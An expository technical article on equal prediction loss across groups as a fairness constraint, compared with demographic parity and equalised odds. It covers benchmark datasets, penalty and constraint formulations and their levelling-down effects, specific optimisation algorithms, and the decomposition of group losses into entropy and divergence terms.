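# Equal prediction loss across groups as a fairness constraint, compared with demographic parity and equalised odds

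## Group losses, the standard fairness criteria and the benchmark datasets

Equal prediction loss across groups is a fairness constraint that requires a machine-learning model's average loss to be about the same for every demographic group, such as women and men. Loss measures how far a prediction is from the actual outcome. The constraint is one of several competing definitions of group fairness. The better-known ones include demographic parity, which compares how often each group receives a positive prediction, and equalised odds, which compares error rates across groups among people with the same true outcome.

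Lenders, courts and employers use predictive models, and a model that is accurate on average can still be much less accurate for one group. An equal-loss constraint targets this gap directly, but a model can satisfy it by becoming more accurate for the group with the higher loss or less accurate for the group with the lower loss.

### From one person's loss to a group's

A model f predicts a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Each person has features X (age, education, occupation and so on), a true label Y, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and a group A, here also 0 or 1. The model outputs f(X), its estimate of the probability that Y = 1. Most uses also need a decision Ŷ, which is usually 1 when f(X) is above 0.5.

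The zero-one loss is 1 if the decision is wrong and 0 if it is right. The squared loss is (Y − f(X))². The cross-entropy, or log loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true label: −log f(X) when Y = 1, and −log(1 − f(X)) when Y = 0. For a woman who does earn more than $50,000, the losses (with natural logarithms) are:

| Model's probability that she does | Zero-one loss | Squared loss | Cross-entropy |
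|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.511 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.916 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.98 | 4.605 |

Cross-entropy has no upper limit. One confident mistake like the one in the last row adds as much to a group's total loss as about 44 predictions like the one in the first row, so a few such mistakes can dominate a small group's average loss.

The group loss is the expected loss over the members of one group:

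L_a = E[ ℓ(Y, f(X)) | A = a ]

where ℓ is whichever loss one has chosen. The loss gap is |L_0 − L_1|, and loss parity is the requirement that

|L_0 − L_1| ≤ γ

for some small tolerance γ, with γ = 0 as the strict version. Khalili, Zhang and Abroshan (2023), in *Loss Balancing for Fair Supervised Learning*, use this definition and call the group with the higher loss the disadvantaged one, a convention with odd results on some datasets.

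With the zero-one loss, a group's loss is simply its share of wrong decisions, and loss parity turns into error parity, also known as accuracy parity:

P(Ŷ ≠ Y | A = 0) = P(Ŷ ≠ Y | A = 1)

Two groups can have equal error rates but different cross-entropies. Suppose everyone's true label is 1, and the model outputs 0.9 for each member of one group and 0.6 for each member of the other. Both groups have an error rate of zero, but their cross-entropies are 0.105 and 0.511. This difference matters when people use the probability itself. Khalili and colleagues point out that medical diagnosis and click prediction need accurate probabilities for each group, while error parity only concerns the decision. Loss parity also applies to regression, where there is no yes-or-no decision.

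Bounded group loss and minimax fairness are related to loss parity, but they constrain the size of group losses rather than the differences between them. Bounded group loss sets a fixed upper limit on every group's loss, and minimax fairness makes the worst group's loss as small as possible.

### The criteria it competes with

Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive predictions:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

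The true label Y appears nowhere in it. Equalised odds brings the label back, as a condition:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1), for y = 0 and for y = 1

Equalised odds requires both groups to receive positive predictions at the same rate among people whose true label is positive (equal true positive rates) and among people whose true label is negative (equal false positive rates). Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates.

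Calibration within groups concerns the score and not the decision:

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = s, A = a) = s, for every score s and each group a

If the model gives some women a score of 0.7, 70% of them should have the positive label, and likewise for men.

A perfect predictor, for which Ŷ always equals Y, makes no errors, so it satisfies both error parity and equalised odds. But it violates demographic parity whenever the groups' base rates (the share of each group whose true label is positive) differ. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, give this as a reason to look beyond demographic parity.

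The base rate also enters error parity, less visibly. Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2023), in *FAIRRET*, a framework for training models under fairness penalties, write all these criteria as a comparison of one ratio across groups. For equal opportunity, the denominator counts only the people with a positive label. For error parity, it counts the whole group. A group's error rate is therefore a weighted average of two different rates:

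error rate = (1 − base rate) × false positive rate + base rate × false negative rate

Two groups with different base rates weight the two kinds of mistake differently, even under the same model.

*Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the differences with an invented example. A model predicts which of 1,000 women and 1,500 men will fail on parole (the "positive" label). The middle column shows the men's results under a first model, and the last column shows their results after retuning. The women's results stay the same.

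| | Women | Men, first model | Men, retuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who fail (base rate) | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Share predicted to fail | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| False negative rate | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| False positive rate | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Error rate | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Share who fail among those predicted to succeed | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.40 |

Under the first model, equalised odds and error parity both hold, and demographic parity misses by only three points. Error parity holds here because the false positive and false negative rates happen to be equal to each other, so the weights make no difference. But a prediction of success is less reliable for men than for women, and 57% of the men predicted to succeed fail. Retuning fixes this, but it breaks equalised odds and error parity and widens the gap in predicted failures to 17 points. Yet the retuned model makes 200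 fewer mistakes about men and no more about women. Someone who insisted on error parity would have to accept those 200 mistakes again or find a better model for women.

### Where the criterion comes from

Error parity came first, in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2016). The paper proposed disparate mistreatment, which occurs when a classifier's misclassification rates differ between groups. It listed five rates to compare: the overall misclassification rate, the false positive rate, the false negative rate, and the error rates among people predicted positive and among people predicted negative. It also allowed the groups' rates to differ by up to a threshold ε, the precursor of the tolerance γ.

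Their case for loss parity over demographic parity depends on reliable labels. When the true outcome can be observed, a difference between groups in positive predictions may have a good explanation, and the concern is a difference in error rates. In settings such as hiring, where the only labels available are past decisions that may be biased, comparing errors makes little sense, and they thought demographic parity the better choice.

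Their own illustration also shows that a classifier can avoid disparate mistreatment by levelling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other. Three fictitious classifiers decide which of three men and three women to stop on suspicion of carrying an illegal weapon. The first is wrong about one man and two women, and the second about no men and two women. The third is the only one free of disparate mistreatment, but it is wrong about two men and two women, so women as a group fare no better than under the other two, and men fare worse.

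Berk and colleagues called the same requirement "overall accuracy equality" and were unenthusiastic about it. It treats true negatives and true positives as equally desirable, which is false in many settings, and they said it is not widely used because it ignores the type of error. Releasing someone who goes on to commit a violent crime counts the same as detaining someone harmless. The errors can be weighted by their seriousness, but someone has to choose the weights.

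The name "equalized loss" dates from Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, and their motive was quite different. They modelled a service whose users may leave. The number of users from group k follows

N_k(t+1) = N_k(t) · π_k(t) + β_k

where π_k(t) is the share of the group that stays and β_k the number of newcomers. If a speech recogniser works badly for non-native speakers, more of them leave, the next round of training data contains fewer of them, and the next model serves them worse still. Zhang and colleagues proved that under fairly mild conditions this loop keeps running in the same direction, and that imposing demographic parity or equal opportunity need not stop it. What helps is to equalise whatever makes people leave. For a speech recogniser that is plausibly the error rate, hence equalized loss. For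 a lender it may be the rejection rate, and then equal loss is the wrong target by the same reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues used the zero-one loss. Khalili and colleagues later moved to losses such as cross-entropy and mean squared error, assuming that the loss is differentiable and strictly convex in the model's parameters.

### The benchmark datasets

Experiments on these criteria rely on a few tabular datasets about people. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, reviewed 558 fairness articles from 2014 to mid-2021 and found Adult in 118 of them, COMPAS in 81, German Credit in 35 and Law School in 17. More than a hundred other datasets each appeared once.

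Most of the sizes below come from *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021). The base rates for Adult and COMPAS come from Zhao and colleagues, and the Law School rates follow from label counts in *A Canonical Data Transformation for Achieving Inter- and Within-group Fairness* (2023). The ACSIncome row uses figures from *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021).

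| Dataset | Positive label | Rows | Base rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (US, 1994) | Income above $50,000 | 48,842; 45,222 after cleaning | Men 0.310, women 0.113 |
| COMPAS (Florida, 2013–2014) | New arrest within two years | 7,214; 6,172 after cleaning | White 0.400, Black 0.529 |
| German Credit (1973–1975) | Borrower paid on time | 1,000 | 0.70 overall |
| Law School (US, 1991) | Student passed the bar exam | 20,798 | White 0.92, non-white 0.72 |
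| ACSIncome (US, 2018) | Income above $50,000 | 1,664,500 | 0.37 overall |

The positive label is good news in every row except COMPAS, where a positive prediction may keep someone in jail.

The "white" group behind the COMPAS figure of 0.400 probably includes everyone who is not Black. Zhao and colleagues use 6,172 rows, of which 51.4% are Black defendants, leaving about 3,000 others. The version in *Reranking individuals* (2024) has only 5,278 rows, which would leave about 2,100 others if it had the same number of Black defendants.

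The table has no base rates by sex for German Credit because nobody can compute them properly. The file stores sex and marital status in a single variable, and one of its codes covers single men as well as women who are married, separated or divorced. Many papers extracted a "sex" column from this variable, and Fabris and colleagues advise treating their results as noisy at best. The sample is also artificial because every applicant had already received a loan and the compilers oversampled bad credits.

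The main problem with the Adult dataset is its $50,000 income threshold. Ding and colleagues traced the data back to the Current Population Survey, a US household survey, and found that in 1994 the threshold was at the 76th percentile of individual income overall, the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. So few Black people and women earned more than $50,000 that their labels are easy to predict. A plain logistic regression is 85% accurate overall, 91.4% accurate for Black people and 92.7% accurate for women.

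Even a rule that predicts a low income for everybody shows the effect, since by the base rates above it is right for about 88.7% of women and 69.0% of men. On Adult, then, men are the "disadvantaged" group in the loss-parity sense, and a method that enforces error parity has to predict better for men or worse for women. Models more often do worse on historically disadvantaged groups, so Adult is an odd dataset for judging whether loss parity protects the people it is supposed to protect.

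Results on Adult also depend on the income threshold. When Ding and colleagues lowered it towards $25,000, models lost significantly more accuracy in satisfying demographic parity or equal opportunity. Less seriously, about 7% of rows have missing values, people tend to under-report their incomes in surveys, and it is hard to say who would need this prediction. Researchers still use the dataset, among them Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*.

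**The ACS tasks.** To replace Adult, Ding and colleagues built five prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, a much larger, compulsory census survey. ACSIncome repeats Adult's prediction task on newer data. The other four predict whether someone on a low income has public health insurance (ACSPublicCoverage, 1,138,289 rows), and whether a person still lives at last year's address (ACSMobility, 620,937), has a job (ACSEmployment, 3,236,107) or commutes for more than 20 minutes (ACSTravelTime, 1,466,648).

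The tasks differ greatly in how much a model can improve on always guessing the more common label. On ACSIncome, that guess is right 63.1% of the time, and gradient-boosted decision trees reach 79.7%. On ACSMobility, the guess is right 73.6% of the time and logistic regression reaches only 73.7%, so its error rates can reflect little besides the mix of labels. Fairness measures also vary widely between states, and a model trained in one state behaves unpredictably in another, so results labelled "ACSIncome" are not always comparable. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) uses only California, with 195,665 rows, while *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) uses the whole country.

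The **COMPAS** dataset is named after a commercial risk score for criminal defendants. ProPublica, an American news organisation, assembled the data from public records in Broward County, Florida, to check the score for racial bias, and the dispute that followed made the dataset a standard benchmark. It contains a processing error that went unnoticed for three years. ProPublica meant to include only people it could follow for two years, but it also kept anyone with a new arrest within two years, however recently they had entered the data. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, counted 998 people who were wrongly included, all of them recidivists. Removing them lowers the two-year recidivism rate from 45.1% to 36.2% overall, from 51% to 43% for Black defendants, and from 39% to 30% for white defendants.

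Correcting the file has little effect on error parity. The difference in base rates stays at 12 or 13 points, the false positive rates do not change, and the accuracy of the COMPAS score goes from 65.4% to 65.8%. Cross-entropy and calibration are affected more because they depend on the predicted probabilities, and a model fitted to the uncorrected file will overstate the average risk by about nine points.

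The labels also have a deeper fault that recounting cannot fix, because they record arrests when the question is who commits crimes. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) gives the example of a heavily policed neighbourhood. Living there makes a new arrest more likely, so a model that uses the address predicts arrests better, but it wrongly implies that the residents offend more. If police catch offenders from one group more often than offenders from another, a model can have equal group losses on arrests and unequal ones on crimes, and no one could detect this from the data. Fabris and colleagues make the same point about equal true positive rates.

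*Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts these objections and reports its COMPAS results only as a technical comparison with earlier work. It seems right to read the other COMPAS results the same way. Zafar and colleagues recommended comparing error rates where one can establish what really happened, which is not possible with COMPAS.

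## How a loss-gap penalty is written and optimised

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over everyone in the data. If the two groups make up shares p_0 and p_1 of the data, that average is

L = p_0 L_0 + p_1 L_1

and a small group has little influence on it. To get loss parity, a developer can either add a penalty for the loss gap to this average or minimise the average subject to a limit on the gap.

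### Penalties, constraints and caps

The simplest penalty is the absolute gap times a weight λ, which the developer chooses:

L + λ |L_0 − L_1|

With more than two groups, the penalty can be the sum of each group's distance from the unweighted average of the group losses, as Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) do in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*. With two groups, squaring the gap gives L + λ (L_0 − L_1)², which is smooth at zero and so suits gradient-based training, but barely penalises small gaps.

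In *Fairly Accurate*, Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues (2024) use a squared penalty, Group Accuracy Parity (GAP), which they built for a model that detects which demographic groups a social-media post targets. With several groups, GAP sums the squared loss gaps between all pairs. It also reweights each group's cross-entropy so that positive and negative labels count equally, which removes the influence of the group's base rate.

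Gupta and colleagues call GAP the first differentiable loss that maps one-to-one to accuracy parity. Both halves of that claim look too strong. Two groups can have equal error rates and very different cross-entropies, so a GAP penalty of zero is not the same condition as error parity. And apart from the label weights, a nearly identical penalty had existed since 2019: the coarse loss variance of Khani, Raghunathan and Liang (2019), in *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy*. It is the variance of the group losses:

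Σ_a p_a (L_a − L)²

With two groups, the coarse loss variance equals p_0 p_1 (L_0 − L_1)², the squared gap times a factor that shrinks when one group is small. The factor is 0.25 for two equal halves and 0.0475 when one group is 5% of the data. Khani and colleagues also penalise plain loss variance, the variance across individuals. It is never smaller than the coarse version, so lowering it also limits the differences between groups, including groups not recorded in the data.

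One can also compute the variance separately for each true label. Let L_{a,y} be the loss among members of group a whose label is y, and L_y the loss among everyone with that label. The penalty is then the sum, over y = 0 and y = 1, of

Σ_a P(A = a | Y = y) (L_{a,y} − L_y)²

A per-label loss gap compares people with the same outcome, so it is a loss-based analogue of equalised odds. Kliachkin and colleagues also give a per-label constraint, but their formula adds the signed gaps for the two labels. If one group's loss is 0.2 higher among the positives and the other group's is 0.2 higher among the negatives, the gaps cancel out. Taking the absolute value or square of each gap before adding them prevents this.

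For error parity, the FAIRRET package of Buyl and colleagues compares the average probability that the model gives to the true label in each group. It can therefore find a difference even when the model makes no errors in either group.

The alternative to a penalty is a hard constraint:

minimise L subject to |L_0 − L_1| ≤ γ

Here the developer sets the tolerance directly, whereas finding a good value of λ takes trial and error. In tests on census data, Kliachkin and colleagues found that the penalised model was sensitive to λ, while the constrained methods were less sensitive to their own settings. Khalili and colleagues used a form between the two as a baseline. It adds t · max(0, |L_0 − L_1| − γ)² to the loss, so the penalty applies only when the gap exceeds the tolerance γ. They began with t = 0.1 and doubled it every 100 steps.

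Bounded group loss and minimax training look similar on paper:

- Bounded group loss: minimise L subject to L_a ≤ ζ for every group a
- Minimax: minimise the largest of the L_a

But neither of them rewards a higher loss. If women's loss is already below the ceiling ζ, raising it gains nothing, whereas under a gap penalty, raising the lower loss by 0.1 shrinks the penalty as much as cutting the higher loss by 0.1.

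### When training raises a group's loss

Suppose group 1 is worse off, so L_1 > L_0 and the absolute gap is L_1 − L_0. Collecting terms, the penalised objective becomes

(p_0 − λ) L_0 + (p_1 + λ) L_1

and its gradient is (p_0 − λ) ∇L_0 + (p_1 + λ) ∇L_1. The penalty moves weight from the better-off group to the worse-off one. Once λ exceeds p_0, the weight on L_0 is negative, and gradient descent pushes that loss up for its own sake, whether or not this helps group 1.

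In Adult, men have the higher loss and the share of women is about 0.327, so the objective rewards worse predictions for women whenever λ is above 0.327. A simple model illustrates the effect by giving everyone the same probability q of earning more than $50,000, regardless of their features. With base rates of 0.310 for men and 0.113 for women, the value that minimises the penalised loss is q = 0.246 + 0.197λ, until q reaches 0.5 and the gap closes.

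| λ | Weight on women's loss | q | Women's cross-entropy | Men's cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.327 | 0.246 | 0.409 | 0.630 |
| 0.2 | 0.127 | 0.285 | 0.439 | 0.621 |
| 0.327 | 0 | 0.310 | 0.461 | 0.619 |
| 0.5 | −0.173 | 0.344 | 0.495 | 0.622 |
| 1.0 | −0.673 | 0.443 | 0.611 | 0.656 |
| 1.3 | gap closed | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

As λ rises to 0.327, women's loss goes up and men's comes down a little, reaching its lowest possible value. Beyond that, both losses rise, and the gap narrows only because women's loss rises faster. The losses are equal when the model gives everyone a probability of 0.5, which is no better than a coin toss and gives both groups a higher loss than they would have with no penalty.

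Real models use features and do better than this, but the weight changes sign at the same λ. The effect is clearest in a flexible model that has sex as an input and can fit each group independently. For such a model, the penalty changes nothing below λ = 0.327, because the best predictions for each group still minimise that group's term. Above that value, training keeps the men's predictions the same and worsens the women's until the losses match.

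For the other penalties the turning point also depends on the current gap, g = L_1 − L_0:

| Penalty | Weight on the better-off group's loss | Negative for women in Adult when |
|---|---|---|
| λ × absolute gap | p_0 − λ | λ > 0.327 |
| λ × squared gap | p_0 − 2λg | λg > 0.164 |
| λ × coarse loss variance | p_0 (1 − 2λ p_1 g) | λg > 0.743 |
| GAP, as coded | 1 − 2λg | λg > 0.5 |

With a squared gap and λ = 1, for example, training pushes women's loss up while the gap is above 0.164 and stops below that. The penalty's effect weakens as the gap narrows, so a squared penalty usually leaves some gap. The GAP row differs because the published code sums the group losses without weighting them by group share.

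The absolute and squared gap penalties are most likely to give negative weights to small, well-served groups. Such a group with 5% of the data gets a negative weight under the absolute penalty as soon as λ passes 0.05. With coarse loss variance, p_0 multiplies the whole expression, so being small does not make a group more likely to get a negative weight. The number of groups also matters. Kliachkin and colleagues settled on λ = 0.4 for five groups defined by marital status. At that value, their formula gives a group with below-average loss a negative weight if its share of the data is less than 0.16 times the number of groups with above-average loss.

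*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) trains models to cope with environments that differ from the training data. One version of the method deliberately puts negative weights on the loss of every training environment except the one with the highest loss, which in the limit forces all the losses to be equal. The paper found that penalising the variance of the losses was simpler, more stable and more effective.

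A hard constraint can also give a group's loss a negative weight. The standard approach attaches a multiplier μ to the constraint L_1 − L_0 = 0, and μ takes the place of λ in the gradient. Barthakur and Chamon (2025), in *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints*, note that the multiplier of an equality constraint may take either sign, while that of a ceiling such as L_a ≤ ζ is zero or positive. A ceiling therefore never lowers a group's weight, but an equality constraint can make group 0's weight, p_0 − μ, negative.

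Finocchiaro (2023), in *Using Property Elicitation to Understand the Impacts of Fairness Regularizers*, similarly distinguishes penalties that change the best prediction for a person from those that do not. Penalties for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equal false positive rates change it, while bounded group loss does not. Bounded group loss can still affect a trained model, because real models are too limited to give everyone their best prediction and fitting them involves trade-offs between people. By the derivation above, a gap penalty with a large λ also changes the best prediction, because it puts a negative weight on the better-off group's loss and so rewards wrong predictions for that group's members.

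### Why the constraint is non-convex

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Convexity makes optimisation much easier, because any local minimum is also a global one. The cross-entropy loss of a logistic regression is convex in the model's parameters, both overall and within each group. But the constraint is on the difference between two groups' losses, and the difference between two convex functions need not be convex.

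Khalili and colleagues give an example with a single parameter x, where one group's loss is x² and the other's is 2x² − x. Both losses are convex, but their difference, x − x², is concave. The losses are equal at x = 0 and x = 1, but at x = 0.5 they are 0.25 and 0. Two models can therefore satisfy loss parity while the model midway between them violates it, so the set of allowed models is not convex and standard convex solvers cannot handle it. Bounded group loss avoids this problem because if two models both keep a convex loss under the ceiling, so does every model between them.

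Replacing the equality constraint with an inequality does not help much. Barthakur and Chamon point out that requiring the squared gap to be at most zero allows the same models but invalidates the existing theoretical guarantees. Allowing a slack of ±ε changes the solution in ways that are hard to predict, and a very small ε can make the problem numerically unstable. They keep the equality instead and alternate between training the model and adjusting μ. They prove that this comes close to the constrained optimum for sufficiently rich models.

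Kliachkin and colleagues conclude that no existing algorithm has convergence guarantees for neural networks in general. One of the methods they tested, the switching subgradient method, checks the constraint on a random batch of data at each step. If the constraint holds to within a tolerance, the method takes a step that lowers the average loss. Otherwise, it takes a step that reduces the violation.

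### ELminimizer

When the group losses are convex, one can find the exact optimum despite the non-convex constraint. ELminimizer, the algorithm of Khalili and colleagues, does this by solving a series of convex problems. For γ = 0 it works as follows:

1. Train the best model for group 0 alone and the best model for group 1 alone.
2. Record group 0's loss under each of these models. The two values are the ends of a search interval.
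3. Take the midpoint c of the interval and find the model with the lowest L_1 among those with L_0 ≤ c. This is a convex problem of the same kind as bounded group loss.
4. If the resulting L_1 is at least c, the common loss has to be higher, so c becomes the new lower end. Otherwise c becomes the new upper end.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the interval is shorter than a chosen ε.

The method works because a looser cap on L_0 lets L_1 fall, so the two losses cross at one point. When the losses are equal, the overall loss equals them both, so the lowest crossing is the optimum. Each round halves the interval, so five rounds reduce its width from 0.3 to below the paper's ε = 0.01. For a tolerance γ > 0, the algorithm runs twice, once with γ added to L_1 and once with γ subtracted, and keeps the model with the lower overall loss.

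The guarantee assumes that the best model for each group does not give that group a higher loss than the other. Inputs that meet this condition are called group-balanced, and the rest are called group-skewed. The crude Adult model is skewed, because even the best model for men gives men a loss of 0.619 and women only 0.461. On these inputs the bisection would run to the end of its interval and return the best model for men, leaving a gap of 0.158. So when the assumption fails, ELminimizer does not reach parity, but it does not level down either. Khalili and colleagues' experiments on Adult compare Black and white people, so they do not test this case.

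A variant that takes less computation solves only unconstrained problems. It trains the best model for everyone, finds the group with the higher loss under that model, and trains the best model for that group. It then searches along the straight line between the two sets of parameters. The overall loss rises steadily and the gap shrinks steadily towards the group's own model, so bisection finds the first point that meets the tolerance. The result is usually not the optimum, but its overall loss never exceeds the worse-off group's loss under the first model. This variant relies on the same assumption.

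Both algorithms need convex losses, so they can't train a whole neural network. Khalili and colleagues suggest training the network normally and then adjusting only its output layer, where the loss is convex. This can reweight the features the network has already learned but cannot add new ones that would help the worse-off group.

They also proved that if some model satisfies bounded group loss at level γ, meaning that every group's loss is at or below γ, then the best model with a gap of at most γ has a loss no higher than γ for one group and no higher than 2γ for the other. This result has little bearing on strict loss parity, because γ has to be as large as a loss that a model can achieve for both groups.

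### Relaxation, resampling and randomised models

**Linear relaxation** replaces the loss inside the constraint with a function that is linear in the model's parameters, which makes the constraint convex. For linear regression, Khalili and colleagues used the signed error, Y minus the prediction. For logistic regression, they used (Y − 0.5) times the model's score before its conversion to a probability, which is positive when the decision is right. The approximation can be poor because positive and negative errors cancel. If predictions are 10 too high for half of a group and 10 too low for the other half, the group's average error is zero, and the relaxed constraint treats it like a group with perfect predictions.

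**FairBatch** changes how often each group appears in the training batches. It was designed for other criteria, and Khalili and colleagues adapted it to loss parity. Each group starts with a sampling rate equal to its share of the data. After every pass through the data, the method compares the group losses. If they differ by more than γ, it raises the sampling rate of the group with the higher loss by 0.005 and lowers the other group's rate by the same amount. In the Adult dataset, men's rate would take 66 passes to climb from 0.673 to 1. Because a sampling rate cannot be negative, FairBatch never trains the model to increase a group's loss. At most, it stops sampling the better-off group. The changing rates bias the gradient, and the method is not guaranteed to reach the optimum. Its results varied a lot between runs.

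The reductions approach turns the constrained problem into a series of ordinary weighted training problems. It attaches multipliers to the constraints, trains a model with the resulting weights, adjusts the multipliers according to how much the model still violates the constraints, and repeats. The result is a randomised model, which picks one of the trained models at random for each prediction.

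Randomising between models removes the non-convexity, because the expected loss of a mixture is the weighted average of its members' losses. Suppose one model has group losses of 0.1 and 0.3 and another has 0.3 and 0.1. Choosing between them with a coin toss gives both groups an expected loss of 0.2. But each prediction still comes from a model with unequal group losses, and Khalili and colleagues object that parity in expectation may therefore lead to unfair predictions. Two people with identical data can also get different decisions.

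For the zero-one loss, the reductions approach handles a negative weight by flipping the person's label and making the weight positive, because rewarding a wrong decision is the same as penalising a right one. If the multiplier on error parity exceeds p_0, the underlying learner therefore trains on flipped labels for the whole better-off group. This does not work for cross-entropy, because its negative is not convex and has no lower bound. Khalili and colleagues judged the approach unsuitable for loss parity for this reason.

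### The minimax game

*Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) sets up minimax training as a game between a learner, which chooses models, and a regulator, which chooses group weights. Each group's weight starts at its share of the data. In each round, the learner finds the model with the lowest weighted loss, and the regulator then multiplies each group's weight by exp(η × that group's loss), where η is a step size. Groups with high losses gain weight relative to the others, and no weight becomes negative. The output is again a randomised model, which picks uniformly at random among the models from all rounds.

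With K groups and losses between 0 and 1, the worst group's loss is within ε of the best possible after ln K / (2ε²) rounds. For two groups and ε = 0.05 that is 139 rounds, each of which requires training a model. A second version minimises the overall loss under a cap on every group's loss, much like bounded group loss. Its proven bound is far weaker, about 16 million rounds for the same two groups and ε, so in practice one would stop much earlier and check the result. Both guarantees assume that the learner finds the model with the lowest weighted loss in every round, which is realistic for linear regression but not for classification error.

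A minimax model is at least as good for every group as any model from the same class with equal losses. If the equal-loss model gives every group a loss of 0.3, no group has a loss above 0.3 under the minimax model. Diana and colleagues use this to describe an "optimal" algorithm for equal errors, which finds a minimax model and then deliberately inflates the error of every group that is doing better than the worst one. The minimax model already has equal losses on group-balanced inputs, so no inflation is needed. Minimax training and strict loss parity produce different models when the inputs are skewed. In the crude Adult example, minimax training stops at q = 0.310, while strict loss parity continues to q = 0.5.

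### What the toolkits offer

The *Mitigation* guide for version 0.7.0 of Fairlearn, a widely used open-source Python toolkit, lists error parity for binary classification and bounded group loss for regression, both using the reductions approach. Bounded group loss supports squared, absolute and zero-one loss but not cross-entropy, and this version has no constraint on the gap between two groups' cross-entropies. Later releases may offer more. The reference pages for version 0.8 still describe the same approach, with multipliers that reweight and relabel the data.

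Fairlearn's tolerance for error parity limits how far each group's error rate may be from the overall rate, so with a tolerance of 0.01, two groups can still differ by 0.02.

AIF360, another large toolkit, wraps Fairlearn's version of the method and also returns a randomised classifier, according to AIF360's *demo exponentiated gradient reduction.ipynb*. Both toolkits require models that they can retrain from scratch many times, which is awkward for large neural networks. Buyl and colleagues wrote FAIRRET as an alternative for PyTorch, a neural-network library. With FAIRRET, a developer adds the penalty to the loss at each training step. The benchmark package of Kliachkin and colleagues implements constraints on the cross-entropy gap itself. A simple gap penalty takes only a few lines of code, so it needs no toolkit.

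### Small groups and noisy gaps

All these methods estimate group losses from a sample, and the estimates are poor for small groups. In the version of the Adult dataset that Khalili and colleagues used, 4,585 of 41,961 people are Black, so a random batch of 100 contains about 11 Black people. With the 8.6% error rate that Ding and colleagues found for Black people, an estimate from 11 people has a standard error of more than 8 percentage points. That error rate is about 6 points below the overall rate of 15%, so many batches will wrongly show a higher error rate for Black people than overall.

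The noise also makes gaps look larger than they are, because a penalty counts random differences in either direction. With batches like these, the average measured gap would be about 7 points even if the true gap were zero, and a penalty would push the model to correct differences that do not exist. The problem is worse with cross-entropy. If the model gives one person's true label a probability of 0.01, that person adds 0.42 to the average loss of a group of 11. Kliachkin and colleagues reduce the problem by sampling the same number of people from each group when they estimate the constraint.

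Bigger batches do not help if the whole dataset contains few members of a group. Diana and colleagues show that the difference between a group's loss on the training sample and its true loss is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size, so the smallest group determines how reliable the result is. Halving the uncertainty takes about four times as many people from that group, and more data on the majority does not reduce it. Khalili and colleagues prove a similar result for the gap itself. On new data it can exceed γ by an amount that depends on the size of both groups, so a model with no gap on the training data can still have one in use.

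Loss gaps are harder to estimate when developers want to protect many groups at once, for example every combination of race, sex, age and marital status. The census data in Kliachkin and colleagues' benchmark allow up to 5.7 billion such subgroups, most of which must be empty. Khani and colleagues prove that no finite sample is enough to estimate the largest loss gap over all possible groups if every group counts equally, however small it is. Estimation becomes possible if smaller groups are given less weight. If each gap is weighted by the square root of the group's share of the population, as in their analysis of loss variance, the data needed for an error of ε grow at worst as 1/ε⁶, so halving the error could take 64 times as much data. This weighting gives small groups a weaker guarantee. For a group with 1% of the population, the bound on the actual gap is ten times the bound on the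 weighted gap.

These proofs by Diana et al. and Khani et al. assume losses between 0 and 1, so they do not cover cross-entropy unless one limits how close predicted probabilities can get to 0 or 1.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a penalty that has little effect on small disparities. Each subgroup has a threshold, and if its measured disparity is below that threshold, the penalty's main effect on the gradient fades exponentially. If every subgroup is well below its threshold, training proceeds almost as if there were no penalty. This avoids correcting for differences that are only noise, but a real gap in a small group can also fall below the threshold, where the main part of the penalty does little to close it.

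## Why accurate and calibrated models still have unequal group losses

A developer with unlimited data, a fully flexible model and no fairness penalty would usually still find a gap in loss between groups. The available features may predict the outcome better in one group than in the other, and more training cannot change that.

### The entropy term and the divergence term

Take a person from group a with features x. Let p be the true probability that this person's label is 1, meaning the share of positives among all members of group a with the same features. If the model outputs q, the person's expected cross-entropy is

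−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

Adding and subtracting the entropy of the outcome, h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), turns this into

h(p) + D(p ‖ q), where D(p ‖ q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The entropy h(p) measures how uncertain the outcome is. It is zero when p is 0 or 1 and peaks at 0.693 when p is 0.5. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. If p is 0.3 and the model outputs 0.5, the entropy is 0.611 and the divergence is 0.082, for a total of 0.693.

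Averaging over the group gives

L_a = H(Y | X, A = a) + E[ D(p ‖ f(X)) | A = a ]

The model f appears only in the divergence term, so training can reduce only that term. The entropy term depends on the group and on the features. Squared loss splits the same way, with p(1 − p) in place of the entropy and (p − q)² in place of the divergence.

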